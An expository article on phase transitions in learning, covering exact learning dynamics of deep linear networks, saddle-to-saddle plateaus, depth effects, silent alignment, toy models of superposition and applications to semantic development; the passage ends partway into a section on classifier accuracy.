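# Phase transitions in deep linear networks and toy models of superposition

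## What a phase transition in learning is, and why small models are used to study it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs fit a set of examples. The loss is a number that measures how bad the fit is. In many training runs the loss falls more or less smoothly, but in others it stays almost level for a long time, drops within a short interval and levels off again. After the drop, the network represents some structure in the data that it did not represent before. Researchers call such events phase transitions, a term borrowed from physics, where it describes changes like the freezing of water.

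Two kinds of very small network have become standard models for studying phase transitions in learning. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. The toy model of superposition compresses many rarely active inputs into a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct them. Both are simple enough that a theorist can calculate where some of the transitions should occur and then train the network to check.

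### Gradient descent, saddles and plateaus

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest as the weights w change, and each training step moves the weights a little the other way: w ← w − λ∇L(w), where λ is a small number called the learning rate. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). This limit is called gradient flow, and theorists like it because they can sometimes solve the equation exactly.

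A network with two weights is enough to produce a plateau. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, reduced a much larger network to this case. The input passes through a weight a and then a weight b, the correct overall multiplier is some positive number s, and the loss is

L = ½(s − ab)².

The loss forms a landscape over the plane of a and b, with two curved valleys along ab = s, where the loss is zero, and a mountain pass between them at the origin. The gradient is zero at the origin, which makes it a critical point. From there, the loss falls along a = b into the valleys and rises along a = −b. A critical point from which the loss can still fall is called a saddle.

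Under gradient flow, da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), so each weight changes at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If both start tiny, they change slowly and the loss stays nearly flat. But they are growing exponentially, and once ab is no longer negligible compared with s, the loss falls quickly, then more slowly as ab approaches s. The drop comes from the same growth that was under way throughout the plateau, not from a separate event.

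Larger networks have many saddles. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) constructs a downhill path through the landscape of a linear network with three weight matrices and three directions to learn, of strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. The path descends in steps, and its flat stretches before the bottom are saddles where the network has learned none, one or two of the directions. Training that lingers near one saddle after another and moves quickly between them is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A plateau is a stretch of time during training, and a saddle, which is a place in weight space, is only one possible cause of it.

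### Three events with one name

Researchers use "phase transition" for at least three different events, which differ in what is varied. A result about one of them need not hold for the others.

In a dynamical transition, the variable is training time. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a move by the weights from near one critical point to near another without encountering a third in between. The weights change position abruptly, and the loss usually drops too. A sudden drop in the loss therefore suggests a transition but isn't enough to confirm it. To do that, researchers need to know which critical points exist and find the weights near one of them during one plateau in the loss and near another during the next. Chen and colleagues first catalogued critical points of a small toy model of superposition.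 In 400 training runs, the plateaus were mostly at loss values from the catalogue.

A Bayesian transition is a jump in the share of posterior probability held by different regions of weights as the number of samples n grows. It involves no training run. Bayesian statistics gives every setting of the weights a probability, starting with a prior φ(w) and updating it on n examples to a posterior proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. With few samples, most of the posterior can lie in a region of mediocre weights because that region has a large volume, in the sense measured by the local learning coefficient. With many samples, the factor n in the exponent makes even a small advantage in loss decisive. Chen and colleagues place the transition at the critical sample size where two regions swap ranks in posterior probability. The jump can be seen by drawing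 many weight settings from the posterior at each of several sample sizes and counting how many land in each region.

In a change of the optimum, the weights with the lowest possible loss switch abruptly from one solution to another as some property of the data or the model varies. That property might be how sparse the inputs are (how rarely each one is active), how much each input counts in the loss, or how wide the network is. Training time and sample size are left out. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the toy model and trained it to store five inputs in two dimensions. The five directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one input rare enough, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposite directions, with the fifth input dropped. They confirmed the switch by plotting the loss of each arrangement and finding that the curves crossed.

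In that experiment, gradient descent found the best arrangement so unreliably that Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the fit with the lowest loss. Someone who trained only once at each setting would have seen jumps caused by the optimiser getting stuck, and could easily have mistaken them for switches in the best arrangement.

The three events need not occur together in the same network. Chen and colleagues found a Bayesian transition from a pentagon to a hexagon in their model, but never saw a training run go from one to the other. Posterior probability can shift from one region of weight space to another even when the two are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier that gradient descent rarely crosses.

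### Continuous and first-order transitions

Physicists describe a phase transition using an order parameter, a measured quantity whose value indicates which phase a system is in. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation; for water and steam, it is the density. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes first-order transitions, in which the order parameter jumps, from continuous transitions, in which it starts from zero without a jump, though its rate of change still shifts abruptly.

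One addition is enough to give the two-weight network a continuous transition. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, here ½β(a² + b²) with strength β. The best solution then has a and b equal in size, and writing σ for that size turns the loss into

½[σ⁴ − 2(s − β)σ² + s²].

When β is above s, the lowest point is at σ = 0 and the network ignores its input. As β falls below s, the lowest point moves away from zero without a jump, following σ = √(s − β). The transition is therefore continuous, with σ as its order parameter.

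Put a third weight in the chain and the loss becomes

½[σ⁶ − 2sσ³ + 3βσ² + s²].

Close to zero the σ² term outweighs the others, so σ = 0 is now a local minimum for every positive β, and the solution that fits the data is a separate minimum. Which of the two is lower depends on β. For s = 1 the switch happens at β ≈ 0.40, where the best σ jumps between 0 and about 0.79, so the extra weight has made the transition first-order instead of continuous.

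Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that this pattern holds for whole linear networks with a single output. Networks with no hidden layer have no transition, those with one hidden layer have a continuous transition, and those with two or more have a first-order transition. Ladewig and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with many outputs, under a condition on how the correlations in the data align. In that setting, each direction in the data has its own transition.

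Ziyin and Ueda also use a stricter definition, which goes back to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. It treats the lowest achievable loss as a function of the quantity being varied, and the order of a transition is the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps. A first-order transition is a kink in this curve, while at a second-order transition (a continuous one, in the other vocabulary) the slope is continuous but the curvature jumps. The lowest loss itself cannot jump in a network of finite depth. When a small change in a setting makes the final loss jump, Ziyin and Ueda explain that training has landed in a local minimum.

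The toy model of superposition has an order parameter too. Elhage and colleagues compute the fraction of a dimension that each input has to itself. This fraction is 1 if the input has its own dimension, ½ if it shares one with an input represented in the opposite direction, ⅖ if it is one of five inputs whose directions form a pentagon, and 0 if the network ignores it. In trained networks, the values cluster at fractions like these.

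### Why strict sharpness needs a limit

In physics, no finite system has a perfectly sharp phase transition. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, argues that the quantities of interest derive from a sum of exponentials, one for each configuration of the system, and a finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth. As the number of particles in a model magnet grows, its magnetisation changes sign more and more steeply, but it jumps only when the number is infinite. More generally, Kadanoff argues that a sharp transition requires an infinity somewhere in the system, usually its size.

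In learning, a sharp transition can come from a limit other than infinite system size. The three-weight network above has an exact jump because the calculation finds the single best solution instead of averaging over many. Ziyin and Ueda treat this choice as the zero-temperature limit, so their results hold for networks of any width. Bayesian transitions involve an average, so with finite data the posterior moves from one region to another over a range of sample sizes. That range becomes narrow relative to the sample size n only as n goes to infinity.

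For dynamical transitions, the relevant limit is initial weights going to zero. In the two-weight network with s = 1, if both weights start at 0.001, gradient flow takes about 4.6 units of time to bring ab to 1% of its target and another 4.6 to bring it from 1% to 99%. If both start at 0.000001, reaching 1% takes 11.5 units, but going from 1% to 99% still takes 4.6. As the initial weights approach zero, the rise from 1% to 99% therefore takes up a vanishing fraction of the total time, though for any nonzero initial weights ab still follows a smooth S-shaped curve.

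Authors use the term "phase transition" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change, not the technical sense that involves infinite system size. For some of their cases they make the stronger claim that the change is first-order, citing two loss curves that cross.

### What a small model is good for

The case for studying deep linear networks, which nobody uses to recognise images, resembles the case for studying the Ising model, which simplifies a magnet to a grid of up-or-down spins. Kadanoff defended the Ising model on the grounds that its simplicity lets one pose and test questions, such as when a phase transition is possible at all, without accurately describing any particular magnet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists deep linear networks as deep learning's counterpart to the Ising model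 and the hydrogen atom. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (Nam, Lee et al., 2025) goes further and urges the field to solve such models before more complicated ones.

Small models allow a fair test of a theory. A theorist can predict the loss at which a plateau will occur and how long it will last before anyone trains the network, so a failed prediction is visible. The experimenter also knows the right answer. Elhage and colleagues remark that nobody has a ground truth for what the features are in ordinary networks, whereas in the toy model the experimenter put them there. Researchers can also drop assumptions one at a time to see which ones the result depends on. Saxe and colleagues derived learning curves for specially arranged starting weights, then compared them with the curves of linear networks started from small random weights and of a network with a nonlinear tanh function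 in its hidden layer. The curves stayed close in both comparisons, though Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement in the nonlinear case to depend on the task.

A small model can mislead because the effect it shows may come from the simplification itself. Physicists can rely on universality, the well-supported finding that very different materials behave alike near a phase transition. The corresponding idea for neural networks has some evidence behind it but much less theory. Elhage and colleagues thought their polygons might be partly a quirk of the toy model, and they were least certain that their results on geometry and learning dynamics, the ones that matter for phase transitions, would carry over.

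The other danger is that similar curves can have different causes. Ziyin and Ueda started linear networks with weight decay at the origin and trained them with added noise. In all the networks with hidden layers, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then fell. With one hidden layer, the loss decreased slowly and steadily from an unstable point. With more, it first rose slightly, because the origin was a local minimum and noise had to push the weights over a barrier. At ordinary magnification the two curves look alike. So when an ability appears abruptly in a large language model, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, and researchers have to examine the weights or test something else the mechanism predicts.

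### The two models

A deep linear network with N weight matrices computes

ŷ = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x,

and training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the correct output y. It keeps the layered structure of a real network, and with it a loss landscape full of saddles and learning dynamics that are nonlinear and change with depth. It drops the ability to compute anything nonlinear. The matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so added depth never enlarges the set of functions that the network can represent, and only the averages and pairwise correlations of the data affect training. One can split the correlation between inputs and outputs into separate singular directions, each with a strength s. These are the modes, and under suitable starting conditions each follows the two-weight equations above on its own, which is what makes an exact solution possible.

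The toy model of superposition computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and b is a vector of adjustable offsets. The matrix W has one column for each input feature but fewer rows than columns, so it compresses the features into a smaller space, and Wᵀ expands them again. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with a factor for each feature's importance. The model keeps a nonlinearity and a shortage of room, and it exhibits superposition: it can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The price is interference, the error that one feature suffers because others point partly the same way, and sparsity lowers that price because overlapping features are seldom active together. The model drops nearly everything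 else. It has no task beyond copying its input, it uses a single weight matrix twice, and in the basic version its features are statistically independent, which those of real data almost never are.

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition disappears without the ReLU. The linear model stores only as many features as it has dimensions, the most important ones, however sparse the data are. They explained this with an equation, adapted from Saxe and colleagues' theory, that has a benefit term for each feature represented and a penalty term for each overlap between features. Without the nonlinearity, the benefit of representing extra features never outweighs the penalty for the overlap.

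## How a deep linear network learns one mode at a time

The two-weight network of the previous section learns a single number. A full deep linear network can have thousands of weights, and how fast each one changes depends on many of the others. Saxe and colleagues showed which starting conditions split the full network into independent two-weight networks, one for each mode, and derived a short formula for when each mode rises.

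### From two matrices to one equation per mode

For a network with one hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x, gradient flow on the squared error gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_x)W₁ᵀ.

The matrix Σ_x contains the correlations among the inputs, and Σ_yx contains those between outputs and inputs. The constant τ, the inverse of the learning rate, only sets the unit of time. The bracketed term is the part of the input-output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. Each weight matrix changes at a rate equal to this error times the other weight matrix, so learning is slow while both are small, as with two single weights.

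These equations contain products of three weights and are hard to solve for arbitrary starting weights. Saxe and colleagues made them tractable with one assumption about the data and two about the starting weights.

The inputs are assumed to be white, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance, so that Σ_x is the identity matrix. Practitioners often transform their data this way before training. The data then affect learning only through Σ_yx, which has the singular value decomposition Σ_yx = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular patterns across the inputs, the columns of U are perpendicular patterns across the outputs, and the diagonal matrix S pairs them, with one strength s for each pair. Each pair is called a mode. The best linear prediction of the output contains each paired pattern from U s times as strongly as the input contains its partner from V.

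One can now write the weights in terms of these patterns, as W₁ = RAVᵀ and W₂ = UBRᵀ, where R is any rotation of the hidden layer. Substituting these into the equations makes U, V and R cancel:

τ dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA)

τ dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ.

The weights are aligned with the data if A and B are diagonal. In that case W₁ sends each input pattern to a hidden direction of its own, and W₂ turns that direction into the matching output pattern. If A and B start out diagonal, then so is S − BA, and so are both right-hand sides, which means that no off-diagonal entry ever appears. The matrix equations fall apart into one pair for each mode,

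τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

and these are the two-weight equations of the previous section. Small random weights do not start out aligned, but the off-diagonal entries, which carry one mode's input into another mode's output, add to the loss, and training drives them towards zero.

The remaining assumption is balance, a = b. Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so the difference a² − b² never changes, and weights that start equal stay equal. For small random weights the difference starts near zero. Here a and b correspond to the lengths of two lists of random numbers, one entry for each hidden unit, and such lengths come out nearly the same when the lists are long. Writing u = ab for the strength of the mode in the network, the pair of equations becomes a single one:

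τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

### When each mode rises

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. The quantity ln(u/(s − u)) increases at the constant rate 2s/τ, and solving for u gives

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting strength. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that climbs from u₀ to s. It passes the halfway point s/2 at

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1),

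and it takes (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 4.39τ/(2s), to go from 10% to 90% of its final height. The strength s sits in the denominator of both expressions, so strong modes start rising earlier and also finish faster. The starting strength u₀ affects only the wait, and only through a logarithm.

Take a data set with three modes of strengths 4, 2 and 1, with τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001 for each:

| Strength s | Reaches 10% | Half-rise | Reaches 90% | Length of rise |
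|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |

The network learns the modes in order of strength, but the steps are not clearly separated. The strongest mode is 90% complete just before the next one reaches 10%, and the second and third rises overlap slightly. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors (s − u)², starts at 10.5, and its decline slows near 2.5 and 0.5 without stopping. Each mode reaches half its final value in less than twice the time its rise takes. Smaller initial values would separate the steps more.

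When the hidden layer has fewer units than the data has modes, the network learns only the strongest modes, as many as it has hidden units. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. Saxe and colleagues took this result from earlier work by Baldi and Hornik. Without weight decay, gradient descent on these networks therefore has no poor local minimum to get stuck in, so a long plateau only delays learning.

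### Why one matrix alone gives no plateau

A network with no hidden layer, ŷ = Wx, follows the equation τ dW/dt = Σ_yx − W, in which no second weight matrix multiplies the error. Each mode then follows τ du/dt = s − u, with the solution

u(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + u₀e^(−t/τ).

This curve is steepest at the start, when the error is largest. Every mode reaches half its strength at about 0.69τ, whatever its size, and if the weights start near zero, the whole loss decays as a single exponential, e^(−2t/τ).

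For a mode of strength 1, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.20τ with either one matrix or two, but the second matrix adds a delay before the rise. It also makes the rise faster for stronger modes and slower for weaker ones, so a network with two matrices learns modes one after another where a single matrix would learn them together.

### What further layers do to the wait

With L weight matrices in the chain, the same assumptions give each mode L numbers a₁, …, a_L and the loss ½(s − a₁a₂⋯a_L)². Each number changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other L − 1. If they all start equal, each is the L-th root of u, and adding up their effects on the product gives

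τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u).

Setting L to 1 or 2 recovers the two cases above. Above L = 2 the equation behaves differently at small u. While u is far below s, the last factor is almost constant, and u grows at a rate proportional to u^(2 − 2/L). For two matrices the exponent is 1, so growth is exponential and the wait is proportional to ln(1/u₀). For three or more matrices the exponent is larger than 1, and a tiny u grows far more slowly than exponentially. Integrating the equation from a small start gives a wait of roughly

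τ / ((L − 2)s) · (1/u₀)^(1 − 2/L),

which is a power of 1/u₀: the cube root for three matrices, the square root for four, and close to 1/u₀ itself for very many. The strength s still divides the result, so strong modes still come first.

For a mode with s = 1 and τ = 1, the equation gives these times:

| Weight matrices | Half-rise from u₀ = 0.001 | Half-rise from u₀ = 0.000001 | Length of rise (10% to 90%) |
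|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 500 | 1.8 |

Making a mode's initial strength a thousand times smaller doubles the wait before it rises in a network with two matrices. The same change multiplies the wait by about 11 with three matrices and by 32 with four, while the rise itself hardly changes in length. Adding a third matrix therefore makes the plateaus far more pronounced.

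Deep networks compare even worse if one fixes the size of the weights in each layer instead of their product. With a weight of 0.1 in every layer, the estimate above gives waits of 10, 50, 333 and 2,500 for three, four, five and six matrices, and each further layer multiplies the wait by a factor that approaches ten. *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, 2019), a summary of Saxe's doctoral thesis, states the general result that deep networks need exponentially more iterations than shallow ones when training starts from small random weights.

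### How a very deep network can avoid most of the delay

Surprisingly, Saxe and colleagues also found conditions under which the learning time stays finite as the number of layers L goes to infinity. They kept the starting product u₀ fixed as they added layers, so the starting weights in each layer must get closer to 1. For large L, the equation is then close to τ du/dt = L u²(s − u), and the factor L makes learning faster with depth. At a fixed learning rate, the learning time would shrink to zero.

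Real training loses this advantage because it takes finite steps, and steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss make training unstable. The largest curvature along the path grows in proportion to L, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/L, which cancels the speedup from depth. An infinitely deep network needs a fixed number of extra iterations compared with a network of two matrices, about cs/u₀, where c is a constant that depends on how close the learning rate is to its limit.

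The delay from infinite depth is finite but can still be large. With s = 1, raising a mode's strength from 0.001 to 0.999 takes about 14c iterations with two matrices and about 1,013c with infinitely many. Starting from 0.5, it takes 6.9c and 7.9c, respectively. Infinite depth therefore adds little training time only when the layers start out aligned with one another and their product already has a strength comparable to the target.

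Saxe and colleagues tested the depth prediction on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained linear networks of fifteen depths, from 2 to 99 weight matrices, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and counted the iterations until the error fell below a fixed threshold. Every network started aligned, with u₀ = 0.001. For each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that reached the threshold in the fewest iterations. The learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/L, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the depth equation on real data, although the experimenters set the alignment by hand.

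They then looked for starting weights that would work as well without being specially arranged. With random Gaussian weights, scaled so that a typical signal keeps its size from layer to layer, learning time still grew with depth. Random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, gave learning times that did not grow. This is because a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. A product of many Gaussian matrices stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks nearly all the rest to almost nothing, so most modes start with a tiny u₀ and take a long time to learn.

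An older method, greedy layerwise pretraining, performed as well as the orthogonal matrices. It first trains each layer to reproduce the output of the one below. In a linear network, this leaves the mode strengths near 1. It also aligns the weights with the task if the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for it. Saxe and colleagues found that this condition held approximately on MNIST.

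Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli revisited the effect of depth in the *Supplementary Information* to a later paper, using a starting strength of 0.02 and learning rates adjusted for depth. They concluded that extra layers slow training only modestly and that the main difference is between networks with no hidden layer and those with at least one. This fits the shape of the learning curves, which are sigmoids for every depth above one, but it fits the length of the plateaus less well when the starting strength is very small.

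### How well the sigmoids match simulations

Almost nobody imposes alignment and balance in practice, so the important test is the comparison with ordinary small random starts. Saxe and colleagues ran this test on a task with 32 mutually perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features, using networks with 32 hidden units. The predicted curves started from a mode strength of one millionth. For seven modes, from the strongest to the thirty-first, they plotted the predicted sigmoid alongside the curves from a linear network and a network with tanh hidden units. A tanh network has no single matrix product to split into modes, so they computed the correlation between its inputs and outputs at each moment and measured how much of each mode that correlation contained.

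They also repeated the simulations from 100 random starts and compared the half-rise times with the formula. They describe the discrepancy as a delay and attribute it to competition between modes that are not yet aligned and to the flattening of tanh at large inputs, both of which the formula leaves out. They call the match for the linear networks "excellent" in one place and "reasonable" in another, where they are also describing the tanh networks.

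For linear networks, this supports using the formula well outside the special starting conditions. The tanh result deserves less weight because the inputs were perpendicular to each other, so a linear map could fit any outputs exactly and the network never needed its nonlinearity. Tanh is also almost linear near zero, and small weights keep the hidden units there during the plateau. Saxe and colleagues do not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

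### Why broad categories come before narrow ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) applied the theory to a question from psychology. Children tend to distinguish plants from animals before they distinguish dogs from cats, and long periods of little change in their development can end in abrupt reorganisation. Earlier researchers had reproduced this pattern by simulating nonlinear networks, but could not say which properties of the data or the network caused it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the pattern from the sigmoid formula.

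Their networks take an item as input and have to output its properties. The smallest example has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and seven properties. All four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The data has four modes. The first covers what all the items share, and the others separate animals from plants, the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose. Their strengths, in that order, are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, or about 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1. Since the wait is roughly proportional to 1/s, the network first learns what all the items share, then the difference between animals and plants, and last the differences within each group. The predicted curves agreed with simulations of a linear network with 16 hidden units and small random starting weights.

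To show that this order does not depend on a hand-made table, Saxe and colleagues generated data by a process that imitates evolution. Each property starts at the root of a family tree with a value of +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. The value passes down the branches, with a small probability of flipping on each one. Each tip of the tree is an item, and the value that reaches it is that item's value for the property. Repeating this independently for many properties makes items more similar if their branches split more recently.

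Apart from one mode that is the same for all items, each mode of such data separates the branches below a single fork in the tree, and its strength depends only on how high that fork is. For eight items on a binary tree, with a flip probability of 0.1 per branch, the relative strengths are 1.19 for the top fork, 0.91 for the two below it and 0.60 for the four at the bottom. The top fork is strongest because all eight items contribute to it, while only two contribute to each of the lowest forks. Ignoring the logarithm, the network takes about 1.3 times as long to learn the middle distinctions as the top one, and about twice as long to learn the finest.

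Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in a preprint with the same title, also worked out the general pattern for trees with many branches at every fork. The time to learn the distinctions at level l is proportional to √(M_l/Δ_l), where M_l is the number of nodes at that level and Δ_l is the extra similarity two items gain when their last common ancestor is at level l instead of one level higher. If every fork has the same number of branches, M_l is multiplied by that number at each level, and the learning time grows exponentially with depth in the tree.

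The network has no built-in bias toward learning broad categories first. Saxe and colleagues constructed similarity patterns in which groups at an intermediate level have negatively correlated properties. This makes the intermediate modes the strongest, so the network learns them first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this may explain why people in some experiments learn categories like "bird" before either "animal" or "robin".

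### Temporary errors and a threshold for learning a category

The theory also predicts that a network will get some facts wrong for a while, even though the data never contained the error and the total loss never rises. In the four-item example, the network's estimate of whether a salmon can fly is a sum of contributions from the modes, on a scale where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Once learned, the mode common to all items contributes ¼, because one item in four flies. The animal mode adds another ¼, because flying is more common among animals than among plants. The mode that separates canary from salmon contributes −½. The network learns this mode last, so its estimate rises towards ½ before falling to the correct value of 0.

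Saxe and colleagues call such episodes illusory correlations and compare them with children's untaught belief that worms have bones. When the gap in strength between the two modes involved is small, an episode's duration is roughly proportional to that gap. These episodes cannot happen in a network with a single weight matrix, because it learns every mode at the same rate and each estimate moves steadily towards its final value. An experimenter can look for this qualitative difference between one matrix and two in individual outputs, without examining the loss curve.

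Another prediction concerns whether the network finds a category at all. Suppose that a data set has N_o items and N_f properties, and that it contains a hidden category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties. Within the category, an item has such a property with probability p; everywhere else the probability is a lower value q. Saxe and colleagues defined the coherence of the category as

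C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · K_oK_f/√(N_oN_f)

and used the theory of large random matrices to show that success depends on all these quantities only through C. When C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. Above 1, it recovers the category more and more accurately as C grows. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, just over the threshold. They ran simulations with many combinations of sizes and probabilities, and plotted against C, the results fell on the single predicted curve. Here the amount of structure in the data is what varies, so the threshold is not a step in training time like the sigmoids.

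The comparisons with nonlinear networks and with children are looser. Saxe and colleagues used the formulas to calculate a two-dimensional map of the linear network's hidden layer, and compared it with a similar map from an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network trained on plants and animals. In both, the items start together in one cluster, which splits into plants and animals and then into smaller groups. The resemblance is visual, and the two networks learned different data sets. For children, the theory reproduces an order of learning, stage-like progress and a type of mistake, but Saxe and colleagues did not fit it to measured ages or durations. They add in the 2018 preprint that a linear model can "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition", since it cannot handle, for instance, properties that depend on context.

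## When the steps of a deep linear network become sharp, and when they vanish

Under the sigmoid formula, every mode rises smoothly, and in the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1 the rises nearly overlapped. Whether the loss falls in visible steps depends on which saddles the network passes and how long it stays near each. The size of the starting weights affects this most.

### The saddles and the route between them

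For a single mode, the gradients b(s − ab) and a(s − ab) are both zero only when ab = s, where the network fits the mode completely, or when a = b = 0, where the mode is missing. A network with several modes is at a critical point when each mode is either completely fitted or missing, so three modes give 2³ = 8 kinds of critical point if the hidden layer is wide enough. One of these is the global minimum, where no mode is missing. At the other seven, the loss can still fall because each missing mode is at the saddle point of the two-weight loss.

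Baldi and Hornik's 1989 result that there are no poor local minima also holds when the hidden layer is too narrow to represent all the modes. If a hidden direction represents a weak mode while a stronger one is missing, gradually rotating that direction towards the stronger mode lowers the loss throughout the rotation.

Training from small weights passes near only a few of these saddles. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, it goes from the point where the network has learned no modes (loss 10.5) to the points where it has learned the strongest mode (2.5), the two strongest (0.5) and all three (0). It skips the saddle at loss 2, where the network has learned the modes of strength 4 and 1 but not 2. Near any saddle, all the missing modes grow exponentially and the strongest grows fastest, so each move adds one mode and raises the rank of the network's overall matrix (the number of independent directions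 it carries) by one. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) credit this saddle-to-saddle mechanism to Jacot and colleagues (2021) and note that Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien had described it for two-layer networks in 2019.

### Smaller starting weights, sharper steps

As the previous section showed, reducing the starting strength u₀ delays a mode's rise without making it longer. With τ = 1 and time measured in units of ln(1/u₀), each mode in a two-matrix network reaches half its final strength s at a time that approaches 1/(2s) as u₀ approaches zero, and the duration of the rise shrinks to zero. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the jumps occur at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the loss curve approaches a staircase whose levels are the losses at the saddles.

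With two matrices, the curve approaches this limit slowly as u₀ shrinks. For a mode of strength 1, the rise takes 32% as long as the wait for the halfway point when u₀ is 10⁻⁶, and still 5% as long when u₀ is 10⁻⁴⁰. With more matrices, the steps become sharp at much larger values of u₀ because the wait is much longer.

Even when each rise is short, steps are visible only if consecutive modes differ enough in strength. Suppose a clear plateau requires one mode to reach 90% of its final strength before the next reaches 10%. In a network with two weight matrices, modes of strength 2 and 1 must then start below about 0.0007. Modes of strength 1.1 and 1 must start below about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, far smaller than in any ordinary training run. Learning closely spaced modes will therefore look smooth in practice, even though each mode follows its own sigmoid.

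### What happens before the loss moves

These calculations assume that the weights are already aligned with the modes. Martin and colleagues dropped that assumption for two-matrix networks with white inputs. They set the output matrix to zero and filled the input matrix with random perpendicular directions scaled by √(2ρ), where ρ is a small number that corresponds to u₀. While the weights are tiny, the error that drives learning is nearly equal to the input-output correlation, so the learning equations become linear and easy to solve. The component of the network's overall matrix along a mode of strength s grows like ρe^(2st).

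A mode starts to affect the loss noticeably only when ρe^(2st) comes close to 1, after a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2s). The directions can settle earlier because they depend on the relative sizes of the modes, and ρ cancels from these ratios. For small ρ, Martin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the subspace of the k strongest directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), up to a constant factor. For strengths of 2 and 1, this bound falls by a factor of 100 every 2.3 units of time, however small the starting weights. If ρ is small enough, the directions are in place long before the loss moves, an effect that Atanasov and colleagues (2022) had earlier named silent alignment.

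Martin and colleagues confirmed both timescales in simulations of networks with 500 inputs and 500 outputs. Across several values of ρ, the curves of alignment error overlapped when plotted against ordinary time, and the loss curves overlapped when plotted against time divided by ln(1/ρ).

They also derive the staircase from this random start. As ρ goes to zero, a network with enough hidden units has completely learned every mode with a strength above 1/(2T), and none of the others, at time T ln(1/ρ). The sigmoid formula gives the same rule for aligned weights, so for two matrices the alignment assumption introduces little error when the starting weights are small.

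The case is weaker for other networks. If the inputs are not white, early alignment should still occur, because the correlations among the inputs drop out of the equations while the weights are tiny, but the later order of learning may depend on the path of training. With more than two matrices, Atanasov and colleagues found in simulations of single-output networks that alignment still came before growth, though no longer on a separate timescale. Martin and colleagues leave a proof for deeper networks as an open problem.

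### Right answers on a flat loss curve

A network's answers can also change a lot while its loss stays flat. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) studies classifiers, which choose the class with the largest output. Dividing all the outputs by a million doesn't change which is largest, so a network can classify correctly while its outputs are close to zero and its loss has barely moved.

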